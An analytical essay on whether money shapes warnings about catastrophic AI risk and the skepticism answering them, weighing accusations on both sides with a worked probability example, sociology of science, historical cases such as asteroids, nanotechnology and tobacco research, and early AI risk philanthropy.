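# How funding incentives have shaped AI risk advocacy and AI risk skepticism

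## The two accusations and how they can be tested

AI risk advocacy is research, campaigning or lobbying that treats catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as serious and urges action on it. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control; existential risk is the extreme case, which includes human extinction. AI risk skepticism is the view that catastrophic risk from AI is very small, too speculative to act on, or a distraction. The two camps argue mostly about the technology, but also about each other's financial motives. Critics of the advocates point out that warnings can attract grants, investors and customers. Critics of the skeptics answer that skepticism protects the profits of AI companies and their backers.

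The argument about money intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. Coxon wrote in a widely read post that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10 percent, according to Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). Seymour and several other commentators replied that the warnings were marketing whether or not they were sincere.

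Four groups matter most in the dispute. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and some of their leaders warn of catastrophe while selling the technology. Philanthropic funders pay for research and campaigning on catastrophic risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces much of this money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good. Technology investors own stakes in companies that regulation could slow down, and some of them spend on politics. OpenAI's leaders do too, and according to the newsletter Obsolete, their money supports an election committee called Leading the Future. Academic and activist critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, want attention on harms that AI already does. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,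 Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender dismisses the companies' warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power".

### The charge that warning pays

Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes the strongest form of the case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. He begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have reversed the method by talking about a future harm instead of casting doubt on present ones. The harm they describe is so large that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look minor beside it, and they present themselves as the only people able to control what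 they have made.

His evidence is a sequence of public events. In March 2023, while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives asked for a halt to work on new language models, but none of them halted their own. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the wording of an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the message worked and kept using it than that there was a secret meeting. The sequence fits his account, but it would look much the same if the executives had meant what they said and von der Leyen had believed them.

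Others say the payoff is sales and investment. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations must appear to sell enormously powerful products, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that the companies also get free press coverage. According to Seymour, developers can also use the danger to justify building AI, by arguing that worse developers will get there first if conscientious ones hold back. He calls the pattern criti-hype, a word for criticism that relies on a technology's inflated promises.

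Another version of the accusation is regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. A further version is aimed at donors. An essay in the magazine Noema, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, attributes the spread of talk about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a movement with money and access, and denies that experts broadly agree on its urgency.

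### The charge that reassurance pays

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, has made the opposite accusation. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, he told the Guardian that large technology companies were diverting attention from existential risk to delay meaningful regulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, he too compared the companies to the tobacco industry. Unlike Kayser-Bril, who thinks AI companies have done the opposite of what cigarette makers did, Tegmark thinks they have copied them.

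The charge rests on an ordinary commercial motive. A company that earns money from AI loses some of it if a government slows the work down, and calling the danger science fiction is an easy defence. Kayser-Bril's own history lends this some support, since he observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter* summarizes Seth Baum's work on a related possibility, that people could deliberately sow doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect research funding. Baum raises this as something that could happen, by analogy with tobacco and fossil fuels. The funding motive would apply to university scientists as well as companies.

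Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, goes further and says it is happening. *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Lakshay Kumar, 2025) reports an interview in which he said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". Fortune quoted him as saying that short-term profit drives research for the companies' owners. Hinton used to work at Google and knows many of these people, which gives the remark some weight, but it is still one man's impression of what others privately think.

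### Four things money can do

Money can influence the debate in four ways, which accusers on both sides tend to treat as one: selection, distortion, amplification and suppression. Selection directs money to people who already hold a view, which makes the view more common without changing anyone's mind, as when a foundation that fears AI hires researchers who already feared it. Distortion changes what a person believes or says, as when an engineer receives stock in a company and gradually stops mentioning a danger she used to raise. Amplification makes an existing view louder or carries it to more people. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a possible example, a commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI. Suppression occurs when money, or the threat of losing it, keeps people from stating a view. Daniel Kokotajlo faced that pressure when he left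 OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

Listeners should discount claims differently depending on how funding affected them. If a funder selected researchers for their views, each may be honest, but the number who agree is poor evidence because the funder chose it. If funding distorts what researchers say, their individual statements are less reliable. A warning that funding only amplifies is as credible as it was before, but repetition adds no evidence. If funding keeps insiders quiet, their silence is not reassuring.

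### Why motive does not settle the matter, and why it still counts

An executive's warning of extinction might still be true even if it was made purely to raise money, because whether an AI system would escape human control depends on how the system works and what people do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that a warning isn't correct just because it loses money. The same reasoning applies to skeptics, so an investor who profits from calling the danger a fantasy may still be right.

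Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should examine the arguments about AI and ignore the executives' schemes. That is sound advice for readers who can assess the arguments. Most people lack the ability or the time to do so, and have to choose between experts who disagree.

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares the novice to a juror who must choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror cannot check the testimony against the event, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still be true, but you no longer have a reason to believe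 them. A financial interest is also evidence about a speaker's reliability, though weaker than a blindfold. Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may be biased or may want something different from what the listener wants, and suspects that this is the usual situation. It is certainly common in AI, where many of the experts work for companies that sell the technology.

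### A worked example

The size of the discount can be calculated, as in this example with invented numbers. A listener starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, then hears from one of three speakers whose incentives are known.

| Speaker | Chance of speaking this way if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from warning, and warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 27% |
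| Pays a price for warning, and warns | 0.3 | 0.03 | about 71% |
| Profits from reassurance, and reassures | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 14% |

The results come from counting cases in 1,000 hypothetical situations that look alike to the listener. The danger is real in 200 of them and absent in 800. The speaker who profits from warning does so in 180 of the dangerous situations (0.9 × 200) and 480 of the safe ones (0.6 × 800). The danger is therefore real in 180 of the 660 cases where this speaker warns, or about 27 percent. The speaker who loses by warning does so in only 60 dangerous situations and 24 safe ones, so the danger is real in 60 of 84 cases, or about 71 percent. The speaker who profits from reassurance gives it in 120 dangerous situations and 720 safe ones, so the danger is real in 120 of 840 cases, or about 14 percent.

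How much a warning changes the listener's estimate depends on the ratio between the two chances in each row. The paid warner is 1.5 times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, while the person who stands to lose by warning is ten times as likely. In the most cynical case, a speaker would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real. The ratio is then one, and the listener's estimate stays at 20 percent. Because such a warning is no reason to lower the estimate, people are mistaken when they conclude that a danger is not real because warning about it is good for business. Nor should the estimate rise when someone offers reassurance that is equally uninformative.

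The same calculation applies to silence. If a speaker who stands to lose by warning says nothing, the estimate falls only to about 15 percent, because such a person usually keeps quiet whether or not the danger is real. If a speaker who profits from reassurance declines to give it, the estimate rises to 50 percent. This is why a statement against interest, a claim that leaves the speaker worse off, is valuable evidence.

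Much of the dispute is about which row of the table a given speaker belongs in. Serazio would put the head of a frontier lab in the first row. Catherina Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, gives a reason to doubt that. Airlines found that naming a fear about their own product hurt them more than saying nothing, and she thinks Anthropic's chief executive is repeating their error. If Gioino is right, Amodei's warnings drive customers away and deserve more belief than Serazio allows. Neither the analogy with airlines nor the observation that powerful things are impressive can settle which row he belongs in.

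### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence help test whether incentives have shaped what a speaker says about AI risk: the timing of the statements, how they compare across firms with different interests, what the speaker stood to lose by making them, whether they match what the speaker says in private, and later events. These tests apply as much to skeptics as to people who warn about the risk.

Timing is the simplest test, because money cannot have caused a belief that came before it. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, uses her diary to make this argument in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. In 2008 she wrote to Yudkowsky to ask why he thought worrying about AI was a good use of a life. The next year she stayed with people who shared the worry and counted about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded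 in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016 Grace led a survey of AI experts whose median answer already gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Scott Alexander (2026) applies the argument to individuals in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Amodei had any job in the technology industry.

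Grace's dates rule out the idea that executives invented the danger, but not that they play it up. One of Grace's readers replied that the fear was obviously not invented for hype but might still be used for it. Another argued that talk of risk implies the product will be momentous and worth the investment, without sounding self-serving, so an executive who found the idea already in circulation could have good commercial reasons to play it up. The same reader thought selection explained part of the pattern, since people who expect AI to be a very big deal are more likely to start AI companies. The dates also don't rule out the influence of philanthropic money, some of which reached the field well before the labs had products to sell. The same test applies to skeptics. If someone published doubts before owning shares in AI, the shares did not cause those doubts.

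Comparing firms helps when dates can't settle the question. If warning about risk helps sell AI, companies with similar products should all start to do it. If reassurance protects revenue, it should come mostly from the firms that would lose most from a slowdown. Grace's reader noticed that the leaders of all three big labs talk about risk at least a little, and inferred that doing so cannot be very bad for business. But the leaders might also talk about risk because it helps them recruit researchers who worry about safety, which is a different commercial motive, or because they believe what they are saying.

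People outside the firms make a useful control group. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent or more. This is good evidence that company pay did not create the concern, though academics may also gain from working on a subject that the world thinks important. Alexander also contrasts three celebrated pioneers of the field. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, is unworried. This is weaker evidence, because three people are too few to show whether self-interest or temperament explains the difference.

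The strongest test in the worked example is what the speaker stood to lose. Kokotajlo risked his equity, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by resigning. Sacrifices of this size are hard to explain as salesmanship. Serazio answers that Coxon's alarm helps to sell AI "intentional or not". Both claims can be true, because the sacrifice is evidence that Coxon was sincere, while the benefit to Anthropic depends on how investors and customers heard the alarm. Speakers may also gain attention, donations or a new post, and the test should subtract those gains from what they lose. A researcher at an AI risk charity who decided that the risk was negligible would also be giving something up, and deserves the same credit.

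Private statements are useful evidence because customers and regulators are not listening. Letters, internal memos or testimony could support Hinton's charge that executives play down a danger they understand. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial example in Sam Altman of OpenAI. In a 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and similar concerns but did not mention that threat. The example is only partial because the blog post was also public and eight years separate the two statements, so Altman may have changed his mind, adapted to a different audience, or both. Speakers also have incentives in private when the listener is a donor or a prospective employee.

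The accusations can be tested against what people did later and whether their forecasts came true. Kayser-Bril faults the executives who asked for a moratorium in 2023 for continuing to build AI. An insincere executive would have kept building, but so would a sincere one who expected rivals to continue, because stopping alone would give them the lead. Forecasts of catastrophe take a long time to check. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, so several years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate or for a skeptic's estimate near zero. Narrower claims can be checked sooner. When a company says that a particular model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can look at what happens once that model, or an equally capable one, is in general use.

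## What sociology of science says about hype, alarm and money

Since the early 1990s, sociologists of science have studied how forecasts about a technology attract money and how the money then changes the forecasts. Some of these technologies have since succeeded or failed, so readers can compare what the interested parties said with what happened. Medical researchers have measured how well a sponsor's interest predicts a study's conclusion.

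### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations holds that forecasts affect the present. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject, but the central idea comes from co-author Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argued that promises turn into requirements.

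A promise broad enough to interest people who want different things brings in money, staff and political support. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that such promises matter most before a venture has a product to sell, when nobody can demonstrate its practical value but investment has to continue. Van Lente and Rip (1998) described how promises also help create protected spaces, where a new technology temporarily faces fewer challenges.

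In return for protection, backers want dates and performance targets, so a general promise becomes a list of things the researchers have to deliver. Competitors feel pressure too, because they can't be sure the promise is empty. Van Lente's example was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Moore's law began as an observation and became a deadline for the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. He later revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies planned products around it, their suppliers designed machines to meet it, and a company that fell behind risked losing customers.

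Sociologists call such expectations "performative", a word Nerlich (2017) quotes from one of the field's founding articles, because describing a future can prompt investment that helps bring it about. The description may still be accurate. Moore's forecast held for decades, partly because many people spent money to make it come true.

In AI, the equivalent promise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 to pursue AGI. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for this vague goal, at least $100 billion in profits.

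Warnings can set off the same process. A foundation that pays for research on AI catastrophe expects ways of preventing it, and the researchers then owe it results. But a mistaken warning is harder to detect than a broken promise. Investors notice if AGI doesn't arrive on time, but if a catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can say that precautions worked, and nobody can check what would have happened without them. Skeptics also make a promise when they say that ordinary engineering will keep AI under control, and that promise could fail very visibly.

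### The hype cycle and the real cases

Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, sells a more definite account of how expectations develop. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle" in 1995. As Gartner describes it, a breakthrough attracts publicity before any usable product exists, and a few early successes push expectations to a peak. Then trials disappoint, interest falls and weaker suppliers fail. The surviving suppliers improve their products, companies learn what the technology is good for, and mainstream buyers adopt it.

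The curve appeals to both sides of the AI dispute. A skeptic who thinks enthusiasm for AI has peaked can treat warnings of catastrophe as part of the same excitement and expect them to fade, while an investor can treat any disappointment as a dip before lasting success.

Real technologies follow the curve much less reliably than this assumes. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that the patterns of hype varied a lot. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, according to the Wikipedia article *Gartner hype cycle*.

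Van Lente and his co-authors also found that how well a field survives disappointment depends on how expectations at three levels interact: those about a particular product, about the field it belongs to, and about what the technology will do for society. A product can fail while the broader hopes survive and keep money coming in. The same should hold for fears. A warning about one AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, can look overdone a year later without much weakening belief in the general danger.

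Even an inaccurate hype-cycle chart can affect investment. A manager who reads that a technology is entering its trough may put off buying it, which deepens the trough. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, suggest that hype has become part of the infrastructure of the digital economy. The chart's influence does not make it a forecast, however, and a person who calls AI "just another hype cycle" still has to say which of several quite different patterns it will follow.

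### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to describe criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and presents them as dangers. For example, if a company says that its advertising software can steer what people do, and a critic agrees and calls this terrifying, both are telling the public that the software works. Vinsel borrowed a phrase from another historian, David Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries" because they are about problems it would be nice to have, ones that assume a technology far better than the existing one.

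Vinsel's argument is partly about money. Governments that funded nanotechnology and synthetic biology also paid academics to study the social consequences. Academics who apply for these grants have a reason to agree that the technology will be revolutionary, since a minor improvement in materials would probably not justify paying ethicists to study it. This incentive could work by selection, if people who doubt the revolution don't apply, or by distortion, if applicants exaggerate.

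Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply a similar argument to recent protests. They draw on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press and public figures portray a marginal group as a threat to society. They think executives at the leading labs are instead driving the panic about AI by encouraging fear of their own products. Protesters who treat "AI" as a single menacing agent then reinforce the companies' picture of it, even when their complaint is about data centers and electricity. Critics of present harms can therefore produce criti-hype, as can people who fear extinction.

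Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they name chief executives, chief scientists and investors as the main proponents of catastrophic risk. Grace's diary describes a community that worried about AI before the leading labs existed, and many academics in her later survey shared the concern. Newspapers seem to pass on less hype than the theory might suggest. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed AI coverage in three leading US dailies and found that it was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

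Calling criticism "criti-hype" also assumes that the promises behind it are inflated, which is disputed in AI. If a company accurately describes a powerful system, a critic who believes the description and worries about the system has made no mistake. Anyone who uses the label needs separate evidence about what the system can do.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, offers a different way to predict who will sound confident. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, examines how sure different people were that American missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much the figures relied on inference, since missiles were tested on flights from California across the Pacific but would have flown over the Arctic in a war. Officers and officials who supported the missile program but got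 its figures from others had fewer doubts. Opponents of the program, including people who preferred bombers, had the most doubts.

MacKenzie plotted uncertainty against distance from the research. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, drops among committed users, and rises again among outsiders. He called the low point the certainty trough.

Applied to AI, the trough predicts that the people most confident in a lab's safety will be its executives, sales staff, investors and lobbyists, rather than the researchers who test its models. It also predicts that the people surest of catastrophe will be donors and campaigners who rely on risk research but don't do it. Criti-hype leads to predictions about confidence in the technology's power instead.

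| Speaker | What criti-hype predicts | What the certainty trough predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who test AI models | Confidence that AI is powerful, if their funding depends on it | Doubts about danger and about safety |
| Lab executives and investors | Warnings, when these make the product look powerful | Confidence that the product is safe |
| Risk campaigners and their donors | Confidence in the danger | Confidence in the danger |
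| Critics of both the labs and the campaigners | Doubts about the power, and so about the danger | Doubts about what either group tells them |

The two ideas imply different things about executives, and neither fully fits what executives say. Some warn of extinction, which the trough does not predict. Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, promise enormous benefits and say that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. If alarm sold AI as well as criti-hype implies, it would be odd for Andreessen not to use it.

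Individual researchers do not always fit MacKenzie's pattern either. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent does fit, since it leaves room for doubt. But Yudkowsky has produced arguments about AI risk for more than two decades, and he claims in the title of his book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a similar exception in climate science, reporting in 2005 that climate modelers can become attached to their models and overlook weaknesses that other atmospheric scientists see. Years of work on an idea can commit a person to it as firmly as a salary does, and this applies equally to computer scientists who have built AI systems and are sure the systems are harmless.

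### Asteroids: when alarm brought support

Felicity Mellor's *Colliding Worlds* (2007) examines how a small group of astronomers persuaded governments to take asteroid impacts seriously. Asteroids were an unfashionable subject before the 1980s. Then evidence accumulated that an impact had helped kill off the dinosaurs, and some astronomers began to argue that another could destroy civilization. They borrowed from science fiction to make their case, and named their proposed search program Spaceguard after a fictional one in an Arthur C. Clarke novel.

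The danger also interested researchers from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program, who needed new work as the Cold War ended. They met the astronomers to discuss how to deflect an asteroid, including with nuclear explosives. Mellor argues that telling a story about a threat from space drew the astronomers toward weapons, because such a story needs a technological rescue. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro were among those who resisted, warning in 1994 that technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it.

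Support did follow the warnings. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide. The agency's inspector general reported that annual spending on the search and related work grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. That growth came many years after the first warnings, so alarm can't fully explain it.

The money paid for telescopes, which astronomers used to find more than nine-tenths of the large asteroids. None was on course to hit Earth within the next century, and this reduced the alarm. Astronomers published the finding although it weakened the case for their own funding. Smaller asteroids were still a real hazard. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people.

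Mellor's evidence, mainly the astronomers' writings and meetings, shows that they promoted the asteroid threat and gained from doing so, but not that they exaggerated the odds. Astronomers can rule out a collision by calculating an asteroid's orbit, but no survey of AI systems can yet rule out a loss of control in the same way.

### Nanotechnology: when dismissal protected a program

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. He also described how self-copying assemblers might escape control and consume the living world, which became known as the gray goo scenario. His promises helped make nanotechnology famous. By 2000 the US government had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly on chemistry and materials. That April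 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in Wired that cited the danger of self-copying machines as a reason to give up some research.

Drexler's vision of the future was now a liability for the program it had helped to inspire. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative and founded a nanotube company, argued that assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he wrote that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would guide reactive molecules into place, roughly as enzymes do. In their exchange, published in Chemical & Engineering News on December 1, 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

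Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Congress had passed the bill in November, so the published exchange can't have affected the vote. But Smalley had been making his argument for at least two years by then, and it gave officials a reason to support nanotechnology without having to address fears about gray goo.

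Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the dispute as a struggle over who could speak for the field and whose work counted as nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. They hold the magazine partly responsible, because its editors turned a range of uncertain views into a duel between two men, one of whom had to be wrong. Drexler also stood to gain, because official recognition of assemblers could have brought money to his research program.

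Smalley's interest did not make his conclusion false. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the kind of self-copying assembler Joy feared, although that does not show that Smalley's particular objections were correct. A critic who knew only about his company and his lobbying would have had good reason to be suspicious but could not have judged the chemistry.

### The funding effect in tobacco and drug research

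Historical cases like these show how an interest might shape a debate. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare many studies of the same question. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. They recorded each review's conclusion, had two assessors rate its quality, and checked whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

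Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero adjusted for the reviews' quality, topic, date and whether they were peer reviewed, and found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. That estimate is imprecise because so few of those authors found harm. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 476, but even 16 is a very large effect.

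The study can't show how the link arose. Tobacco companies recruited consultants whose views suited them and had lawyers supervise research they paid for. Selection and distortion probably both contributed.

Drug research shows a smaller effect. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had no company sponsor. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

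Poor laboratory practice does not seem to explain the difference. On most standard checks for bias, the sponsored studies did as well as the others, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. That leaves other decisions, such as testing a new drug against a weak rival or leaving unfavorable results unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less with their results.

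Most writing on catastrophic AI risk is more like the tobacco reviews than like drug trials, since it weighs arguments and scattered evidence with no fixed procedure. Drug companies have to run trials according to a written plan, and regulators may inspect the data. Someone writing a review decides which studies to include and what they show overall, which leaves more room for a conflict of interest to affect the conclusion.

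Both measurements concern companies that paid for good news about their products. Researchers who think they are protecting the public can be biased too. Mark Cope and David Allison (2010) called this white hat bias. They found that most papers citing two studies of sugary drinks and obesity overstated the evidence against the drinks. Allison had received money from food and drink companies, so the paper is also open to suspicion of bias. But anyone can check its central claim by comparing the citations with the original studies.

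### Why AI risk has no equally clean measurement

A researcher could copy part of the tobacco study for AI by collecting papers on catastrophic risk, recording their conclusions and looking up who paid for them. The result would be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 papers funded by risk-focused foundations concluded that the danger was serious, compared with 30 of 100 funded by AI companies. The foundations might have influenced their researchers, the companies might have influenced theirs, or both might have funded people who already agreed with them.

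With tobacco, other evidence shows which group was wrong, because large studies of nonsmokers link passive smoking to lung cancer and heart disease. With a drug, an independent trial can test a sponsor's result. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would happen at most once, so forecasts of either can never be scored against a series of outcomes. Adjusting for quality would also be difficult. Medical researchers broadly agree on what makes a review careful, while people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what counts as a good argument. A neutral comparison group would be small, because companies fund many academic computer scientists.

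Vicsek and her co-authors found that newspaper articles took a more positive tone only when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own AI tools. This links self-interest to tone, but it concerns products in general and can't show that the interest caused the tone. Following the same researchers before and after they took a grant or a job would help to separate selection from distortion.

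### Two studies of AGI hype

Without such data, recent academic work on money and AGI has relied on close reading. Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at an undefined future date, which nobody can check now. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will arrive and what it will do lets promoters revise their claims. Deep hype can therefore last much longer than ordinary hype, which collapses when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts statements by industry leaders and others into nine kinds of uncertainty, and argues that fear and hope both keep investors interested. The paper treats extinction warnings as wishful worries that draw attention away from present problems and make executives look like responsible guardians.

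The quotations show how loosely people talk about AGI. In September 2024 Sam Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and by January 2025 he was saying OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves says that such shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but does not compare the dates of the forecasts with those of funding rounds. In 2011, long before the current investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, so this example from the paper gives the idea little support.

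The paper also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman testified to the US Senate. The letter came out in March 2023 and the testimony was in May, so Altman's appearance can't have started the sequence of publicity that the paper describes. The paper also groups Andreessen, who opposes almost any restraint on AI, with Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down its development. If both positions count as evidence of the same strategy, it is hard to imagine a statement about AGI that would count as evidence against it.

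The argument also relies on AGI being technically infeasible, which was already contested when the paper appeared. The paper cites two researchers who claimed in 2023 that language models had achieved AGI. As AI systems become more capable, fiction can explain less of the excitement about AGI.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, reads a much smaller sample more closely, comparing Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other in 2024. Barkett finds that both men distance themselves from prophecy but then make prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without letting them change the forecast, and make companies like their own seem necessary without discussing their commercial interests. Altman and Amodei lead rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so have reasons to sound different.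 Barkett therefore attributes the similarity partly to the position their companies share.

Two essays are weak evidence for that. Barkett acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the resemblance, and that the study includes no comparable company that avoids this rhetoric. A useful comparison would be an equally hopeful essay by someone with no stake in AI. If it used the same rhetoric, that rhetoric would be typical of optimistic forecasts and have little to do with corporate position.

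The essays complicate the claim that AI companies mainly sell fear. Altman's says very little about danger, and most of Amodei's is about curing disease and ending poverty. Amodei explains that he had previously focused on risks partly because companies that praise AI's benefits can "come off like propagandists". A cynic could read this as an admission that warnings make a company more credible, but from the wording alone it could equally be an honest account of why a worried executive avoided sounding like a salesman. Barkett makes no claim about whether readers believed either author, since a close reading of the essays provides no evidence about their audience. To find out whether such essays influenced funding, a researcher would need to know what investors, donors and legislators did after reading them.

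## Philanthropic grants and the growth of AI risk research

Foundations publish many of their grants, so outsiders can check who funded AI risk research, who received the money and when. The records show that people worried about AI for years before there was much funding for work on it. They also show that the field now depends on a handful of donors, several of whom have owned shares in AI companies.

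### Before the large grants

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its official purpose was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself. By 2003, Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which made the institute's project look much more dangerous. He reached that view at least two years before Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a donor.

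The institute received modest matching gifts. Thiel matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–06, and five years later Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched $125,000. In 2009 two former employees stole about $119,000 from the institute, more than Thiel's match. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors.

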